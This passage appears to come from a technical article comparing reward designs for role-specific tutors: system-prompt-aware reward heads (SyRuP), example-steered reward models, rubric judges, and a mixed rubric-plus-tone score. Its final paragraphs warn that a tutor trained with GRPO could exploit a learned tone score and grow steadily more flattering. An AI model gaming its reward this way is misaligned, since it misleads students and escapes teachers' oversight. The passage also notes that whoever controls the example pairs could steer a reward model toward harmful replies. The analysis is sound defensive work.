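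### A reward that reads the role's description

Some designs keep the skill of judging in the weights but take the role from the input. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, trained a small network, called a reward head, to read the system prompt, which is the text a developer uses to set a model's role before a conversation. The head guides the model while it writes instead of grading finished replies. At each step, the model proposes its ten likeliest next tokens, and a program picks the token v with the highest value of

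ℓ(v) + 0.05 r(v) + 2Δ(v).

Here ℓ(v) is the model's raw score for token v, and r(v) is the reward head's score. Δ(v) is the difference between ℓ(v) under the real system prompt and under a neutral one, so it measures how much the role already affects the model's choice.

The team trained the head on about 65,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, the rejected reply answered the same request but followed a different system prompt, so general quality was a poor guide to the right choice. The team compared heads that had no access to the system prompt, heads that processed it in one stream with the conversation, and heads that stored it separately and used it for each token. SyRuP uses the third kind. The choice of head made the clearest difference when r(v) was used alone. Adding Δ(v) narrowed the gaps because it adds information about the system prompt whichever head is used.

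GPT-4o-mini graded replies from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a scale from 1 to 5, using rubrics specific to each system prompt. The model scored 3.25 without guidance, 3.43 with the reward head alone, 3.68 with Δ(v) alone and 3.95 with both (SyRuP). With rubrics for other system prompts, the same replies scored 3.12 without guidance and 3.58 with SyRuP. SyRuP's lead fell from 0.70 points to 0.46, so about two-thirds of the improvement seems to come from general quality or from requirements that the rubrics share, not from following the particular role.

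A harder test used long conversations in which the user's instructions contradicted the system prompt, much as the film student's request conflicts with the tutor's role. SyRuP raised the share of fully correct replies from 6.5 to 25.0 per cent, which is a large gain, but most replies were still not fully correct.

### A reward steered by examples

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) replaced the written standard with examples. Their reward model reads a few examples, each with a request, a preferred reply and a rejected one, and then scores new replies by the standard the examples imply. A developer can change the standard by changing the examples, without retraining the model.

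The model gives each reply a utility and a confidence value. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two utilities into μ, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B. The confidence values determine how sure the model is of μ. Training starts from the assumption that every value of μ is equally plausible, and a penalty of strength λ/N discourages the model from moving far from it, where N is the number of example pairs. For a pair in which people preferred A, the training loss is lowest at

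μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ at 0.1, this is 0.92 for one example and 0.99 for sixteen, so the penalty makes the model less certain when it has seen few examples.

On RM-Bench, the accuracy of the model that reads example pairs rose from 60.5 per cent with one pair to 67.6 with eight and 70.8 with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2 with no examples, and a prompted Qwen3-4B judge scored 70.3. The advantage of using examples was therefore flexibility more than accuracy. With the preferences in the examples reversed, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89 per cent of the time. Conventional reward models can't do this, and putting 64 example pairs into the conventional model's input lowered its accuracy to 67.8 per cent.

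The same flexibility is a risk, because anyone who controls the examples can make the model prefer harmful replies. Hong and colleagues recommend restricting access to such examples and keeping separate safety filters.

Examples can also be ambiguous. Eight pairs in which coaching beats a finished text would fit the intended rule, but they would fit "prefer short replies" and "prefer replies that end with a question" equally well. A rubric can separate these rules in one line, but a developer using examples would have to add more pairs, such as one in which a long coaching reply beats a short finished text.

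### Comparing the three

A scalar reward model usually takes less compute to run than a judge that writes out its reasoning, but compute is no longer a strong argument against rubrics. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter judge used a probe, a small classifier, to return verdicts without writing any text. A model trained on this judge's rewards improved from 0.232 to 0.643 on a set of scientific questions. The same training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its answers reached 0.594.

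Weights can also be partly inspected. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to express what a preference model has inferred in ordinary language and to edit it. A language-model judge compares options on named dimensions, and regression then finds a direction that corresponds to each dimension.

| | Written rubric | Example pairs | Norm in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73–85% with human rubrics in RubricBench; not measured against the other two on one role | 70.8% on RM-Bench with 64 pairs; not measured for a role | 88.3% for characters (RoleRM); 84% for tutoring (*MathTutorBench*) |
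| Cost per score | One call, or one per criterion; judges that write text cost 16–357 times as much as decision models | One pass, with a longer input for each added pair; cost not measured | One pass with no written reasoning; cost not measured against a judge |
| Data for a new role | No labels to start, but expert time and some marked replies for checking | 8 pairs gave 67.6% and 64 gave 70.8%, though not for a role | About 4,600–4,900 pairs per quality (Fang and colleagues); about 205,000 in all for RoleRM |
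| Speed of correction | Applies from the next call, sometimes with side effects | Applies from the next call; effect of changing one pair not measured | Needs new comparisons and retraining; time not measured |
| Openness to inspection | Anyone can read the norms, but has to test the verdicts | Anyone can read the pairs, but has to infer the rule; success not measured | Behavioural tests, or translation into named dimensions; reliability for a role not measured |

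The accuracy figures come from different tests, so the first row can't be used to rank the methods. A fair test would take one professional role and give a judge the full guidelines, give a second model a few dozen of the experts' comparisons, and give a third model thousands of them. All three would score the same new replies. The row on correction covers only the scorer, not a tutor already trained on its scores.

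Putting a norm in a reward model's weights seems most attractive when the norm is stable, experts apply it consistently, and nobody will need to cite it in a dispute. An encouraging tone may meet these conditions, but the limits of a tutor's authority don't, because schools will want to change them and students will want to contest them.

### Rules for the limits, examples for the tone

Since different norms suit different methods, a developer can combine them. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training Socratic tutors, has one judge score everything from answer leakage to emotional support against written criteria. A mixed design would keep the rubric for C1 to C3 and replace C4 with a learned tone score t between 0 and 1:

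score = 0 if the reply fails C2, and otherwise (2c₁ + 4c₂ + 3c₃ + t) / 10.

A finished text scores 0 even if it is charming and has a high t. A coaching reply that passes C1 to C3 scores 0.92 if t is 0.2 and 0.99 if t is 0.9. Teachers can still read and edit the prohibition, and nobody has to define a fitting tone. To learn t, the developer could collect several thousand comparisons, or try a few dozen with a model steered by examples.

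All of those comparisons should be between replies that pass C2. Otherwise, annotators who like finished texts could train the tone model to reward such texts, and it might then favour coaching replies that come as close as possible to writing the assignment.

The small weight on t gives less protection than it seems. Once all the replies to a request pass C1 to C3, only t separates them, and GRPO scales even tiny differences in t into full-sized advantages. Late in training, the tutor would therefore learn mostly from the one part of the score that teachers can't read. If the tone model overvalued praise, the tutor could become steadily more flattering without breaking a written rule. A developer could reduce this risk by treating replies above a certain t as equal, and by having teachers regularly compare the tone of new and older replies.
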